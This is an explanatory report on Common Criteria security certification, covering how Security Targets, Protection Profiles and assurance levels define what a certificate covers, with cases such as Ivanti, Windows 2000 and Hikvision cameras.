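# Common Criteria security certification and what it implies for internationally recognized AI testing

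## What the Common Criteria is and how a product gets certified

The Common Criteria (formally the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, or ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for checking the security claims that vendors make about IT products. A vendor writes down what its product does for security, an accredited laboratory examines the product against that document, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. In July 2025, 35 nations belonged to the arrangement under which governments accept one another's certificates, according to *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), an advisory from the US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. Few other arrangements have had governments rely on each other's tests of complicated software for so long, so this one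 is worth studying for anyone who wants AI tests to be recognized in more than one country.

The standard exists because buyers have no practical way to check a product's security themselves. A government agency that buys a router, for example, will send much of the traffic between its offices through a box it cannot inspect. The vendor knows how the firmware works but has an interest in making the sale. The agency could hire its own testers, but then every other agency would have to do the same, and the vendor would go through a new examination for each customer. With certification, one laboratory examination can serve many buyers, provided they understand what the laboratory examined. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's survey of how evaluations go wrong, also starts from the point that the agency relies on certification because it cannot audit the product itself.

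### From the Orange Book to ISO/IEC 15408

The US Department of Defense wrote the first influential set of criteria, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book after its cover. It ranked systems on a single scale, so a higher class generally required both more security functions and stronger evidence that they worked. In the early 1990s France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined their national criteria into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which graded the evidence separately from the functions. Canada published its own criteria, the CTCPEC, in 1993.

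A company selling to several of these governments could therefore face several evaluations under different rules. The six governments agreed to merge their criteria, and work on the Common Criteria began in 1993. It also drew on the Federal Criteria, a 1992 US draft that introduced the Protection Profile (PP), a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products such as firewalls or smartcards. *CC2022 is here*, a short history by the testing laboratory atsec, is the source for this detail and dates the first ISO version to 1999.

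The Common Criteria keeps ITSEC's separation of functions from evidence. *Functional requirements* specify what the product must do, such as encrypt an administrator's connection. *Assurance requirements* specify what evidence and testing must support the claim that it does. A vendor can choose ready-made packages of assurance requirements, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) 1 to 7, which grade the depth of the evaluation, not the security of the product.

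For most of the standard's history, the participating governments wrote the text and ISO published it afterwards. In 2022, ISO published the new edition first and the governments followed with their own version. That version, Common Criteria (2022), was the first major revision since 2017 and expanded the standard to five parts. Much of what it added was already widespread practice, including "exact conformance", under which an evaluation may not go beyond the profile the vendor claims to meet.

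ISO (2026) issued a fifth edition of Part 1 in May, and iTeh Standards' *May 2026* (2026) lists a new edition of the companion methodology. Not all laboratories have switched to the new text. *Current certifications*, a project list from the Swedish firm Combitech, still cites the 2022 edition in entries numbered 2026.

### One router, from contract to certificate

Suppose a company called Halden makes a router, the H40, and wants to sell it to US defense agencies. The H40 will have to go through the US *scheme*, meaning the set of rules and bodies under which a country runs Common Criteria certification. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency manages, runs that scheme and acts as its certification body.

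Halden begins by hiring a laboratory. DoD OIG counted nine, all commercial companies accredited by the US standards institute NIST and approved by NIAP. Halden and the laboratory agree on which Protection Profile to evaluate the router against. The natural choice is the one for network devices, a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP), meaning one written by an international technical community of vendors, laboratories and governments.

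Next, Halden writes a Security Target (ST), which sets out the security claims for this particular product and the assumptions they depend on. The ST identifies the Target of Evaluation (TOE), which is the part of the product being evaluated, in a named version. For Halden, that is the H40 hardware with firmware 6.2. The ST then lists the functional requirements, such as that remote administrators connect only over encrypted channels and that the router logs every failed login.

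It also lists Halden's assumptions: the router stands in a locked room, the directory server that holds staff passwords works properly, and administrators follow the ST's policies at all times. The directory server lies outside the boundary, and the laboratory will not evaluate it. According to a note in Common Criteria, evaluators typically make the same assumption about administrators. Under the US rules, the ST has to match the profile requirement for requirement, and Halden has choices only where the profile offers them.

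The laboratory checks this document before relying on it. For this check and the rest of the evaluation, it follows the Common Evaluation Methodology (ISO/IEC 18045), which breaks each assurance requirement into "work units", small checks that an evaluator must carry out and record. For the work units that concern documentation, Halden must supply a functional specification that describes the router's security interfaces precisely enough to compare with the ST, and records that tie the version number on the certificate to the firmware image the laboratory is testing. Patel reports that vendors often get these documents wrong, for instance by assembling the specification from datasheets, and the documents then go back and forth between the vendor and the laboratory until they are adequate.

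The evaluator then unboxes the router and follows Halden's setup guide step by step to reach the *evaluated configuration*, the exact settings and environment in which the router is examined. The guide matters because customers will later use it to reproduce those settings.

Halden's ST lists twelve cipher suites, which are named combinations of encryption algorithms. In outline, the evaluator tests the encrypted channel by connecting to the router many times, offering one suite at a time, and watching the network traffic to see which ones the router accepts. In Patel's example, only nine work. Such a discrepancy usually has a mundane cause, such as a list copied from an older product. Halden would then have to correct the ST or change the firmware, and a firmware change mid-evaluation can invalidate weeks of recorded tests.

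The evaluator also presents forged or broken credentials and checks that the router refuses them. Refusals are harder to document than successes. When a router rejects a wrong password over an encrypted link, the recording shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection but not why the connection closed, so part of the evidence must come from the evaluator's notes.

NIST runs a separate validation program for cryptographic algorithms, and NIAP policy requires every algorithm Halden claims to already have a certificate from that program if NIST tests that kind of algorithm. A certificate for the wrong mode, key size or processor stops the evaluation, regardless of the laboratory's assessment of the code. The laboratory also searches public records for vulnerabilities reported in the product and tests for the known ones.

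The laboratory records all of this in an Evaluation Technical Report (ETR), along with its verdicts and the reasons for them. NIAP's validators review the reports and supporting documents for technical accuracy and completeness, without repeating the tests, and send back questions about any problems they find. If they are satisfied, NIAP issues the certificate and adds the H40 to its Product Compliant List and to the international list of certified products. According to Patel, the process usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

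The agency that wanted a router can now read the ST and the certification body's summary, both of which are public. Most schemes call the summary a certification report, while NIAP calls it a validation report. NIAP's listing also links to the setup guidance and to a report on the laboratory's test activities. The ETR stays confidential, so an outsider can see what Halden claimed and that the laboratory was satisfied, but cannot fully check how the laboratory got from the evidence to its verdict.

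### What the certificate means

Taken literally, a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, using the Common Evaluation Methodology, and that a certification body reviewed the work. For example, a US certificate from June 2026 in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a research database of certificates, covers only "Junos OS 24.2R2 for EX4400", which is one release of Juniper's operating system on one line of switches.

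The certification body does not claim that the product is free of vulnerabilities. Its certificate does not cover features outside the TOE boundary, the next firmware release, or the same router with different settings. If Halden's customer turns on a service that the setup guide said to leave off, the certificate no longer applies to that customer's router. The certificate also does not approve the network around the router. Under Common Criteria, permission to operate a system in its real surroundings is a separate decision, and the evaluation is only one input to it. Common Criteria also leaves the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms to other assessments.

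The standard itself describes these limits. It defines *assurance* as "grounds for confidence" that the TOE meets its functional requirements, so the confidence covers only those requirements. The introduction states that purchasers should consider which properties the laboratory evaluated, and by which methods, before deciding whether a product suits them. It also states that applying the standard to irrelevant properties or unsuitable products can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

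In an interview for *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, said that most people take "certified" to mean that a product meets all the criteria it should. She said it actually means that the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope the documents define. She thinks a procurement manager without a security background could need more than an hour just to find which version and configuration the certificate covers and what it excludes.

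A product can be certified without a test of its main feature. In February 2024 NIAP certified Ivanti Connect Secure, which is sold as a virtual private network (VPN), a product that lets staff reach an internal network through an encrypted tunnel. Ivanti had chosen the profile for network devices instead of the one for VPNs, so the certification did not include testing of the VPN, as DoD OIG found. NIAP's list did not make that clear. NIAP officials replied that system owners were responsible for using only certified features and should read the profile documentation. That is a fair reading of what a certificate means, but it leaves buyers with some of the work that certification was meant to spare them. In February 2025 NIAP changed its policy, and vendors must now choose a profile that includes the product's core feature.

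### Who needs certificates, and how many there are

Vendors put up with the process mainly because some customers are not allowed to buy uncertified products. The clearest such rule is Policy No. 11 of the US Committee on National Security Systems. Its February 2025 version requires the heads of US departments and agencies to choose from NIAP's list when they buy commercial IT products to protect national security systems. These are systems that hold classified information or are used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. Systems for routine payroll and administration are excluded. The rule dates back to at least 2013, since NSA (2023) cites a revision from that year and names the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments among the buyers. Anyone else may use the list voluntarily. According to Patel, certificates also decide purchases in regulated industries.

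The market this creates is small. The Spanish testing laboratory jtsec counted 382 products certified in 2024 in its *CC Statistics 2024*, which draws on the international portal and the certification bodies' websites. That was down from a record 470 in 2023, but close to the 365 to 387 certified each year from 2020 to 2022. Although the standard is more than 25 years old, sec-certs held only 6,788 certificates in August 2026, including expired ones.

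It is also concentrated in a few kinds of product. jtsec found that 85 percent of the products certified in 2024 used a Protection Profile, and three profiles dominated:

| Protection Profile | Products certified in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Security chips (the kind in smartcards) | 80 |
| Network devices | 57 |
| Printers and copiers ("hardcopy devices") | 35 |
| Electronic passports and similar travel documents | 19 |
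| Application software | 17 |

The chip maker NXP alone had 37 certified products that year, compared with 13 for the network company Cisco. Over the history of the standard, chips and smartcards make up 29 percent of certified products by jtsec's count and about a third by sec-certs' count. Much of the experience with evaluating products this way therefore comes from small devices that do a fixed set of things.

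France certified 74 products in 2024, the United States 73 and the Netherlands 69, but they did different kinds of evaluation. jtsec lists all 73 American certificates under a Protection Profile with no assurance level attached, while France issued 41 of its 74 certificates at EAL5. Network devices were the most common product type in North America, and the Protection Profile for chips was the most used in Europe. atsec's *One year of EUCC* describes how the EUCC, the European Union's own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, has since replaced the national schemes there. One EUCC certificate, from September 2026, covers a Nokia network access device at EAL3.

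## How the security claims and the tested configuration are chosen

The laboratory tests a product only against its Security Target, which the vendor writes. Much of a certificate's value therefore depends on decisions the vendor makes before testing starts about what to claim, what to assume and which parts of the product to include in the evaluation.

### Inside a Security Target

An ST starts with the threats the product faces and the assumptions about where it will run, then sets objectives that would deal with the threats, and then turns those objectives into testable functional requirements. Halden can take most of this for the H40 from version 4.0 of the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), produced by the international technical community for network devices (ND iTC).

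*Threats* describe what an attacker might do, such as exploit a weak administrator password or change the router's security settings without any administrator noticing. The profile links each threat to the requirements that counter it, so weak passwords lead to rules on password length, and unnoticed changes lead to rules on logging.

*Assumptions* are conditions that the evaluators take as given. Halden's locked room and reliable administrators come from ND iTC's list. ND iTC also assumes that those administrators install updates regularly. Each assumption removes something from the evaluation. For instance, because ND iTC assumes physical protection, the profile has no requirements for tamper resistance.

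Under another of these assumptions, the profile covers data that starts or ends at the router, such as an administrator's session or the logs, but gives no assurance about traffic that merely passes through. This might surprise the agency that wanted a router for the traffic between its offices. Vendors of firewalls and other specialized devices can add modules that cover more.

*Objectives* apply either to the product or to its operational environment. Objectives for the product lead to functional requirements, which the laboratory tests. Customers are responsible for meeting the objectives for the environment, and the laboratory cannot check whether they do. Most of these objectives restate an assumption as a duty. For example, the assumption that administrators are trustworthy becomes the objective that they follow the guidance. ND iTC wrote out only the environment's objectives and linked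 the threats directly to requirements, a shortcut that the standard calls "direct rationale".

*Functional requirements* mostly come from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard, though a profile can define extra ones. The ST also has a summary specification, in which the vendor explains how the product meets each requirement.

The *boundary* is simple for a physical router, since the TOE is the whole box. For a virtual router, which is software running in a virtual machine, the vendor can either leave the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, in the environment or put it inside the TOE. If the hypervisor is in the environment, the ST includes only as assumptions that someone has configured it correctly and that it keeps the virtual machines separate. If it is inside the TOE, it has to meet the requirements, and the laboratory has to test every claimed platform unless the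 vendor can show that the platforms are equivalent. Certificates for the same router software can therefore differ in whether they cover the hypervisor.

### One requirement, from blank to test

The requirement with the code FIA_AFL.1 is meant to stop attackers from guessing an administrator's password remotely. ND iTC left blanks in it. An *assignment* is a blank that the vendor fills with its own value, and a *selection* is a choice from a fixed list. Halden might fill them in like this:

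| Blank in the profile | Halden's entry | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: the range within which an administrator can set the number of failed logins allowed | 3 to 10 | Sets a limit by following Halden's guide, fails that many logins, then checks that the router refuses the correct password |
| Selection: lock the account until an administrator unlocks it, lock it for a set time, or offer both | Lock for a time that the administrator sets | Tries the correct password just before the time runs out, which must fail, and again just after, which must work |

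The tests come from a companion document that ND iTC (2025) released on the same day as the profile. The evaluator also reads the ST, which must explain how the router counts failures, and the guide, which must explain how a locked-out administrator gets back in. The evaluator must also confirm that an attacker cannot use the lockout to block every administrator at once, for instance because the device's own console never locks. If any of these activities fails, the whole evaluation fails, apart from rare exceptions that the certification body must approve.

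This is about as concrete as security requirements get, so two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the H40. But the evaluator may test only what Halden claimed. Halden did not select unlocking by an administrator, so the evaluator does not test it, even if the router has that feature. The wording also sets no upper limit on the range, so a vendor could enter "3 to 1,000".

The requirement also applies only to passwords that the router checks itself. Halden's customers keep staff passwords on a directory server, which is outside the boundary. Under ND iTC's note, the rules on lockout, password length and password storage do not apply to logins through such a server. The router must still offer at least one login method that it verifies itself, so the evaluator may well have a lockout to test. But a customer whose staff all log in through the directory server depends on that server's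 lockout, which this evaluation did not examine.

### How a vendor can narrow the claim

The standard also allows a vendor to write an ST without a profile, which gives the vendor much more freedom. The easiest way to use that freedom is to leave components out of the evaluation. In Microsoft's *The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations*, a former evaluator illustrates this with an imaginary operating system called JeffOS. Its maker wants to sell to governments and treats certification as a cost, so it submits only the kernel and the bare minimum of drivers and utilities, with no graphics or complicated network protocols. The maker still gets a certificate and can advertise that JeffOS is certified.

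The writer recalled that every vendor he worked with in his early days as an evaluator asked at some point for "the minimum changes" needed to pass. He also saw why vendors did not lose customers by doing this. If no competitor has its DNS server evaluated, a customer who needs one is equally badly off with all of them. He suggested that a vendor could win customers by evaluating a wider and more useful configuration. This argument suited Microsoft commercially. Its paper *The importance of Evaluated Configuration* compared Windows Server 2003 with SUSE Linux, both certified at EAL4 with additions, and pointed out that the Windows evaluation covered more of what a server does.

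A vendor can also keep a function in the product but assign responsibility for it to the operational environment, as with Halden's directory server. The ST then contains an assumption instead of a claim. Patel accepts that each such delegation may be reasonable, but warns that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out".

The remaining option is to exclude the attacker by assumption. Two certificates show how far this can go, one for an operating system with a government-written profile and one for cameras with no profile.

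### Windows 2000 and its non-hostile users

In 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 at EAL4. Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that buyers could learn nothing useful from this level alone. He gave the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could write software that very reliably paints it red and have it evaluated at EAL4. The customer has to read the requirements the software was evaluated against to know what the certificate means.

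The requirements for Windows 2000 came from NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999). The agency wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual attempts to get around security. NSA stated that the profile was not meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. It assumed that authorized users would cooperate and that any other computer the system communicated with would be under the same management and security policy. CAPP listed no threats because NSA had derived the objectives from Defense Department policy.

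Shapiro's translation for ordinary buyers began "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and it also told them not to install software unless they completely trusted its developer. The advice about the Internet follows directly from the assumption about other computers, but the advice about software follows less directly. NSA had warned that CAPP did not fully address "malicious system development", and Shapiro counted the viruses that Microsoft had sometimes accidentally shipped on CDs as an example.

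On a mailing list, Jim Hughes objected that NSA had described CAPP as suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002) replied in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that the word was unfortunate. He thought people in the Common Criteria community worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult and so modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were.

Shapiro was not neutral, because he was building a rival research operating system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7. But he was fair to Microsoft on the main point, writing that CAPP was the most complete operating system profile available and that commercial Unix-like systems did no better. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) complained that people kept linking to the essay as if it had discredited the Common Criteria. Jarvis thought readers often overstated what an EAL implies about security,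 and added that profiles had not caught on as their supporters had hoped because they were optional and slow to write. None of this contradicts Shapiro's reading of CAPP.

NSA, not Microsoft, wrote the assumption of friendly users into the profile (CAPP), which it had derived from a class in the December 1985 edition of the Orange Book. The 2002 certificate therefore relied on assumptions about computing from before most offices had an Internet connection. Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista also earned certificates under CAPP, according to Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security*. When the XP and Server 2003 certificates came out, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) reminded readers to look beyond the EAL to the profile and its assumptions.

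### Cameras on a network without attackers

SERTIT (2018), the Norwegian certification body, certified 35 network camera models from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision at EAL2, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws (certificate SERTIT-115). Hikvision did not claim conformance to a Protection Profile, so it defined the security problem itself.

In the ST, the cameras run on a local network completely isolated from all others, including the Internet; the administrator and users are trustworthy; and attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network".

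Together, these assumptions exclude most of the attackers a camera's owner would worry about, including someone who unplugs an outdoor camera and connects a laptop to its cable, and anyone who tries to reach the camera from the Internet. The assumptions are hard to reconcile with the threats Hikvision lists. One of those threats is an attacker who intercepts the video on its way to the recorder and alters it. Under the assumptions, an attacker could do this only from a machine that already belongs on the network, such as a recorder they have taken over.

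Another listed threat is an attack that interrupts the video. Under one of the objectives, however, the operational environment must stop internal attacks on availability. On an isolated network every network attack is internal, so the camera itself has little left to resist. Despite this objective, SERTIT's report lists no threat that the environment counters.

The laboratory repeated 16 of Hikvision's 44 tests and devised seven more, aimed at the encryption, the web interface and weaknesses typical of such cameras. None of its penetration tests succeeded. These results are useful to an organization that keeps its cameras on a separate, locked-down network. SERTIT told buyers to read the ST, respect its conditions and never use self-signed certificates on the cameras. Hikvision's own message was broader. In Security Buyer's *Hikvision achieves Common Criteria certification*, the company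 presents the certificate as a sign of its commitment to customers "on reliability and cybersecurity". The certificate expired in September 2023.

### Why customers may run something else

Even a sensible ST describes one configuration, which customers may never use. Patel's paper describes in detail how this happens. It draws on Patel's experience evaluating network and server products at one commercial laboratory in the US scheme between 2019 and 2021, as well as on the standard, published profiles, STs and certification reports, and earlier research. It sorts the problems into nine classes, numbered E1 to E9 in roughly the order of an evaluation.

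To be included, a failure had to recur across vendors and product types, correspond to a specific check in the evaluation methodology, and be preventable by a product team. Patel does not fully follow the last rule, attributing two of the nine classes of failure to the evaluation model itself. None of the laboratory's own cases appear, because of client confidentiality. Patel makes no claim about how often any failure happens, so the paper can explain why the tested configuration differs from the one in use, but not how many customers this affects.

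Class E1 covers badly drawn boundaries. If the boundary is too wide, the vendor has to supply design evidence for parts it does not control, such as another company's software library, and the evaluation stalls. If it is too narrow, the certificate leaves out what customers rely on. According to Patel, the people who set the scope are often marketing staff who want to certify as much as possible or consultants looking for the smallest claim that will pass.

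Certification bodies sometimes push back. Patel cites a Canadian ST whose revision history records that the vendor "expanded the TOE boundary" to answer the certifier's comments. In the ST for a Red Hat server product, Red Hat narrowed the boundary in one revision by removing requirements and widened it in a later one by adding components. These two examples do not show how often a certifier catches a boundary that is too narrow.

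Class E2 arises when a vendor picks a profile to get into a market and then finds that the product cannot meet it. The profile may require local log storage that the device doesn't have. Or it may have been written for a self-contained device, while the product is software that depends on its host computer. The vendor then has to change the product, renegotiate the claim or give up. Vendors may be tempted to build a special mode for the evaluation. Patel describes setup guides that switch the product into its certified mode but disable a feature claimed in the ST, so a customer who needs that feature has to leave the certified mode.

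The customer also has to find the certified mode, which is the subject of class E8. Patel relies more on personal experience here than for scoping or conformance, where the argument rests on public documents. Evaluators are often the first people to follow a vendor's setup guide from start to finish. They find steps missing or in the wrong order, or menus that the vendor renamed two firmware versions earlier, and sometimes they can recover only with a factory reset. Administrators in the field usually have less time and less information than evaluators, who have the ST's exact description of how the device should be configured.

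Some settings disappear when the device restarts unless the administrator saves them. If the guide omits the save command, an administrator can set up the evaluated configuration and lose it at the next reboot without warning. The instructions are often in a separate Common Criteria supplement, while administrators work from the ordinary manuals. Patel thinks administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists.

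The paper's main remedy is a command that shows administrators whether a device is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years, and some vendors already ship tools that check the configuration automatically. The command would also help detect configurations that drift after certification.

### What exact conformance fixes and what it leaves

The main reply to the narrowing problem is to stop vendors from choosing their own claims. How well this works depends on how closely an ST has to follow its profile, and the standard defines three types of conformance:

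- Under *demonstrable conformance*, the vendor can state the problem and the requirements differently, if it shows that its version solves the same security problem at least as well.
- Under *strict conformance*, the ST must include every requirement in the profile, and the vendor may add more.
- Under *exact conformance*, the ST must include every mandatory requirement, and the vendor may add only those that the profile lists as optional or that follow from its selections.

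The network device profile requires exact conformance, and the US scheme made this its general approach when it moved away from EALs. Halden cannot drop the logging requirements just because its logs are poor. It also has to use the profile's threats and assumptions, so it cannot add an assumption that attackers are kept off the local network. The JeffOS strategy fails as well, because every vendor has to meet the same core requirements. Since the tests are public, a buyer can find out in advance how a laboratory will test any router on the list. This is an improvement on both the JeffOS case and SERTIT-115.

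A protection profile helps only where a suitable one exists and the vendor has to use it. A minority of certified products still have no profile. Where there are several profiles, the choice between them matters a great deal, as it did when Ivanti had a VPN product certified as a network device. NIAP's 2025 rule that the profile must include the product's core feature closes that gap in the United States.

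The profile also leaves some choices to the vendor. ND iTC lets the vendor decide whether the evaluation includes mutual authentication, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity, and treats that decision as part of drawing the boundary. The vendor also decides whether to support an external login server and, for a virtual router, whether the hypervisor is inside the boundary. The rules can be flexible when a product does not fit them. Patel cites a case in which a product lacked the local log storage that its profile required, and the US scheme settled the matter with a ruling.

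Exact conformance also moves the power to narrow a claim from the vendor to whoever writes the profile. That can still go wrong, as it did with CAPP, a shared, government-written profile that assumed non-hostile users. ND iTC's assumptions are much easier to defend, because a government agency can provide a locked room and a competent administrator, and can protect the traffic between its offices by other means. But the agency has to know that it needs to protect that traffic. If it reads "certified router", it would be wrong to conclude that a laboratory has checked how the router protects the traffic, and the same is true of every other router certified against the baseline profile alone.

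Because of this uniformity, vendors get no credit for exceeding a profile's requirements. If Halden builds a better defence than the profile requires, the laboratory will not evaluate it, because ND iTC's rule is that "no additional functionality will be evaluated". The former evaluator at Microsoft had hoped that vendors would compete by having more of their products examined. Under exact conformance, they can do that only with options and add-on modules that a profile's authors have already approved.

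## What assurance levels measure, and how much of the work is documents

The Security Target settles what the laboratory will examine, and the assurance requirements settle how closely. The standard groups assurance requirements into classes, six of which apply to an ordinary product:

- *Development* covers the vendor's descriptions of the product, from its outer interfaces down to the source code.
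- *Guidance documents* covers the setup guide and the administrator's manual.
- *Life-cycle support* covers how the vendor tracks versions, protects its development site and delivers the product.
- *Security Target evaluation* covers whether the ST is complete and consistent.
- *Tests* covers the vendor's own tests and the laboratory's.
- *Vulnerability assessment* covers the search for weaknesses that an attacker could use.

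Each class contains numbered components, and higher-numbered components are more demanding. An EAL is a fixed selection of these components. According to Common Criteria, the scale balances the amount of assurance against the cost and feasibility of getting it. The table shows what each level adds to the previous one. *Semi-formal* descriptions use a restricted notation, such as class diagrams, and *formal* ones use mathematics. *Attack potential* is a score for the effort an attack needs.

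| Level | Design documents | Development controls | Testing | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of interfaces | Unique version label | Laboratory tests the product against its specification | Search of public sources, then penetration tests |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Security architecture, basic design | Version-control system, secure delivery | Vendor supplies its own tests, laboratory repeats a sample | Draws on the design documents; basic attack potential |
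| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller interface and design descriptions | Site security, life-cycle model | Vendor shows that its tests cover the interfaces and basic design | No change |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete interface description, design by module, source code | Automation, problem tracking, defined development tools | No change | Draws on source code; enhanced-basic attack potential |
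| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal descriptions, well-structured internals | Version control for development tools, coding standards | Vendor tests against the modular design | Moderate attack potential |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy, simpler internals | Stronger site security, complete automation | More rigorous coverage | High attack potential |
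| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal specification and high-level design | Measurable life-cycle model | Vendor tests down to the code, laboratory confirms all the vendor's results | No change |

The levels have been stable. The 2022 edition kept them from version 3.1 (atsec, *CC 2022 Transition*, 2024). ISO published a new edition of Part 5 in April (ISO, 2026), and the draft for it kept the same components at every level (ISO, 2024).

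The laboratory's own functional testing barely changes as the level rises, and the component that governs it is the same from EAL2 to EAL6. The higher levels mostly add evidence that the vendor has to produce and the laboratory has to read. Only five of EAL4's 24 components belong to the tests and vulnerability classes, and three of those five concern the vendor's own tests. This count gives only a rough idea of how much of an evaluation is documents, because it doesn't measure hours of work, but it does explain why vendors experience the process mainly as writing.

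A vendor can also add components to a level, which the plus sign in "EAL4+" indicates. A procedure for handling reported flaws is a common addition. Common Criteria forbids such additions when an ST claims exact conformance to a profile.

### The H40 goes from EAL2 to EAL4

Halden's router has no assurance level in the United States. Suppose Halden also wants to sell it in a country whose scheme still grades by EAL, and writes an ST for that scheme without a protection profile.

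For EAL2, Halden gives the laboratory a description of the router's interfaces, an outline of its design and the results of Halden's own tests. The laboratory repeats some of those tests, runs a few of its own and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic resources could use. EAL2 is meant to require no more of a vendor than good commercial practice.

Then a customer asks for EAL4. Eleven components change: three concern design, five development controls, two testing and one vulnerability analysis. Halden now has to describe every security interface completely, describe the firmware module by module, and supply the source code for all the security functions. The laboratory analyses a subset of that code. Halden also has to document how it protects its offices, who can change the code, which tools it uses and how it tracks bugs, and to show that its tests cover each interface and the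 main parts of the design. Ten of the eleven changes therefore concern Halden's documents, records, procedures and tests. The other requires the laboratory to search harder for weaknesses, using the source code.

Suppose a Halden engineer left a maintenance account in the firmware and no document mentions it. At EAL2 the evaluator would have to guess that it exists. At EAL4 the evaluator could see it in the login code, if the subset includes that code. The new development controls would make it harder for an intruder to plant such an account, but they would probably not reveal one that an employee left by accident.

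According to the Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line. Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security vendor, estimated that development time can double when a vendor aims for EAL4 instead of EAL2 (reported in Jackson, *The Common Criteria*, 2007).

### Two products at EAL4

Suppose a rival's router also reaches EAL4. Halden claimed encrypted administrator sessions, a lockout and logging. The rival claimed only passwords and logging, and assumed that administrators connect over a separate, trusted network. The rival's router could send passwords unencrypted and still meet all its claims.

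A buyer can discover this by reading both STs, but differences in code quality are much harder to discover. Two vendors can make identical claims, supply equally good documents and pass the same tests, yet one can still have made more programming mistakes in the parts nobody examined.

NIAP used to warn buyers about this, calling the EAL merely "a convenient reference for the amount of analysis and testing" in a statement that Route Fifty's *Under attack* reprinted in 2007. Windows 2000 was an earlier example. At a 2003 congressional hearing covered in Route Fifty's *Government, industry debate the value of Common Criteria*, the Purdue security researcher Eugene Spafford observed that worms had repeatedly got into the certified system, for which Microsoft had by then issued more than 100 patches.

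Vendors treated the levels as a score anyway. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by Corsec, a consultancy that prepares vendors for certification, describes an "arms race" in which vendors picked a level to match or beat their competitors, up to EAL4+, the highest that all participating governments then recognized. Of the 186 validated products that Route Fifty counted in 2007, 90 were at EAL2, 33 at EAL3, 53 at EAL4 and five at higher levels.

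### At the test bench

Functional testing compares what the vendor wrote with what the product does. Patel's class E3 covers cases where the two disagree. Some do no obvious harm to security, such as the ST that lists twelve cipher suites for a product that offers nine. Functional testing also catches a router that silently accepts an outdated protocol its ST says it rejects, or one that trusts a server after the evaluator has deliberately broken the chain of digital certificates that proves the server's identity. The certificate flaw is serious because it could let an attacker impersonate the server.

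Patel thinks vendors rarely make these false claims on purpose. The evaluator discovers them in the middle of testing, when discovery is most expensive. The tests for profile-based evaluations are public, so the vendor could have run them first.

Class E4 concerns the evidence. For each test, the evaluator needs a recording of the network traffic and screenshots, tied to the exact firmware and configuration. With hundreds of tests and several devices on the bench at once, keeping these files in order is a substantial job. Most security requirements specify what a product must not allow, so the evaluator spends much of the day trying prohibited actions to confirm that the product refuses them.

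A refusal counts only if it happens for the right reason. If the H40 rejects a broken certificate chain because its clock is wrong, it has not passed the test. The recording may not show the reason, as with the wrong password on an encrypted link. Patel proposes that products log why they refused, which would take little work and would also help administrators.

Under a profile with prescribed tests, the laboratory tests every claimed requirement, so coverage looks complete. In class E6, Patel describes three ways in which it is thinner than it looks:

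- *The product's role.* When the H40 acts as a server, the evaluator's computer starts each connection and can vary it freely. When the H40 acts as a client, for example to send its logs elsewhere, the router has to start the connection and the evaluator can vary only what its commands allow. Patel sometimes had to copy the test tools onto the device.
- *Failures that nobody can cause from outside.* A router may have to refuse to start if its self-test fails. To check this, the laboratory may need special firmware from the vendor, and then it is no longer testing the firmware that customers get.
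- *Combinations.* The evaluator tests each requirement by itself. No prescribed test checks, for instance, whether a router that resumes an earlier session still notices that the other side's certificate has since been revoked.

The certificate records the same pass for a thoroughly tested requirement as for a thinly tested one. EAL-based evaluations have a similar problem, since the vendor writes the test plan and the laboratory measures the plan's coverage against the vendor's own functional specification. Patel's account of these three classes relies mainly on personal experience.

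### "You are testing the paperwork"

The best-known complaint about the Common Criteria came from Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. He told Route Fifty in 2007 that evaluators were testing "the paperwork" instead of the product. He would have accepted an evaluation that cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but he thought a vendor with millions to spend should spend them on the product. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at Symantec, said his company was "just going through the motions".

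Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 certificate, made the argument more carefully. He said even the high levels required a rigorous match between code and specification but no review of the code for bugs, so a buyer could trust the specification but not the implementation. He also objected that outsiders could not repeat an evaluation, because the source code and the evidence were secret.

Taken literally, Paller's claim is wrong, because the laboratory tests the product at every level, including EAL1. Shapiro's claim is more accurate but somewhat overstated. From EAL4 upwards, the laboratory uses source code when it looks for vulnerabilities, even if it analyses only part of that code at EAL4.

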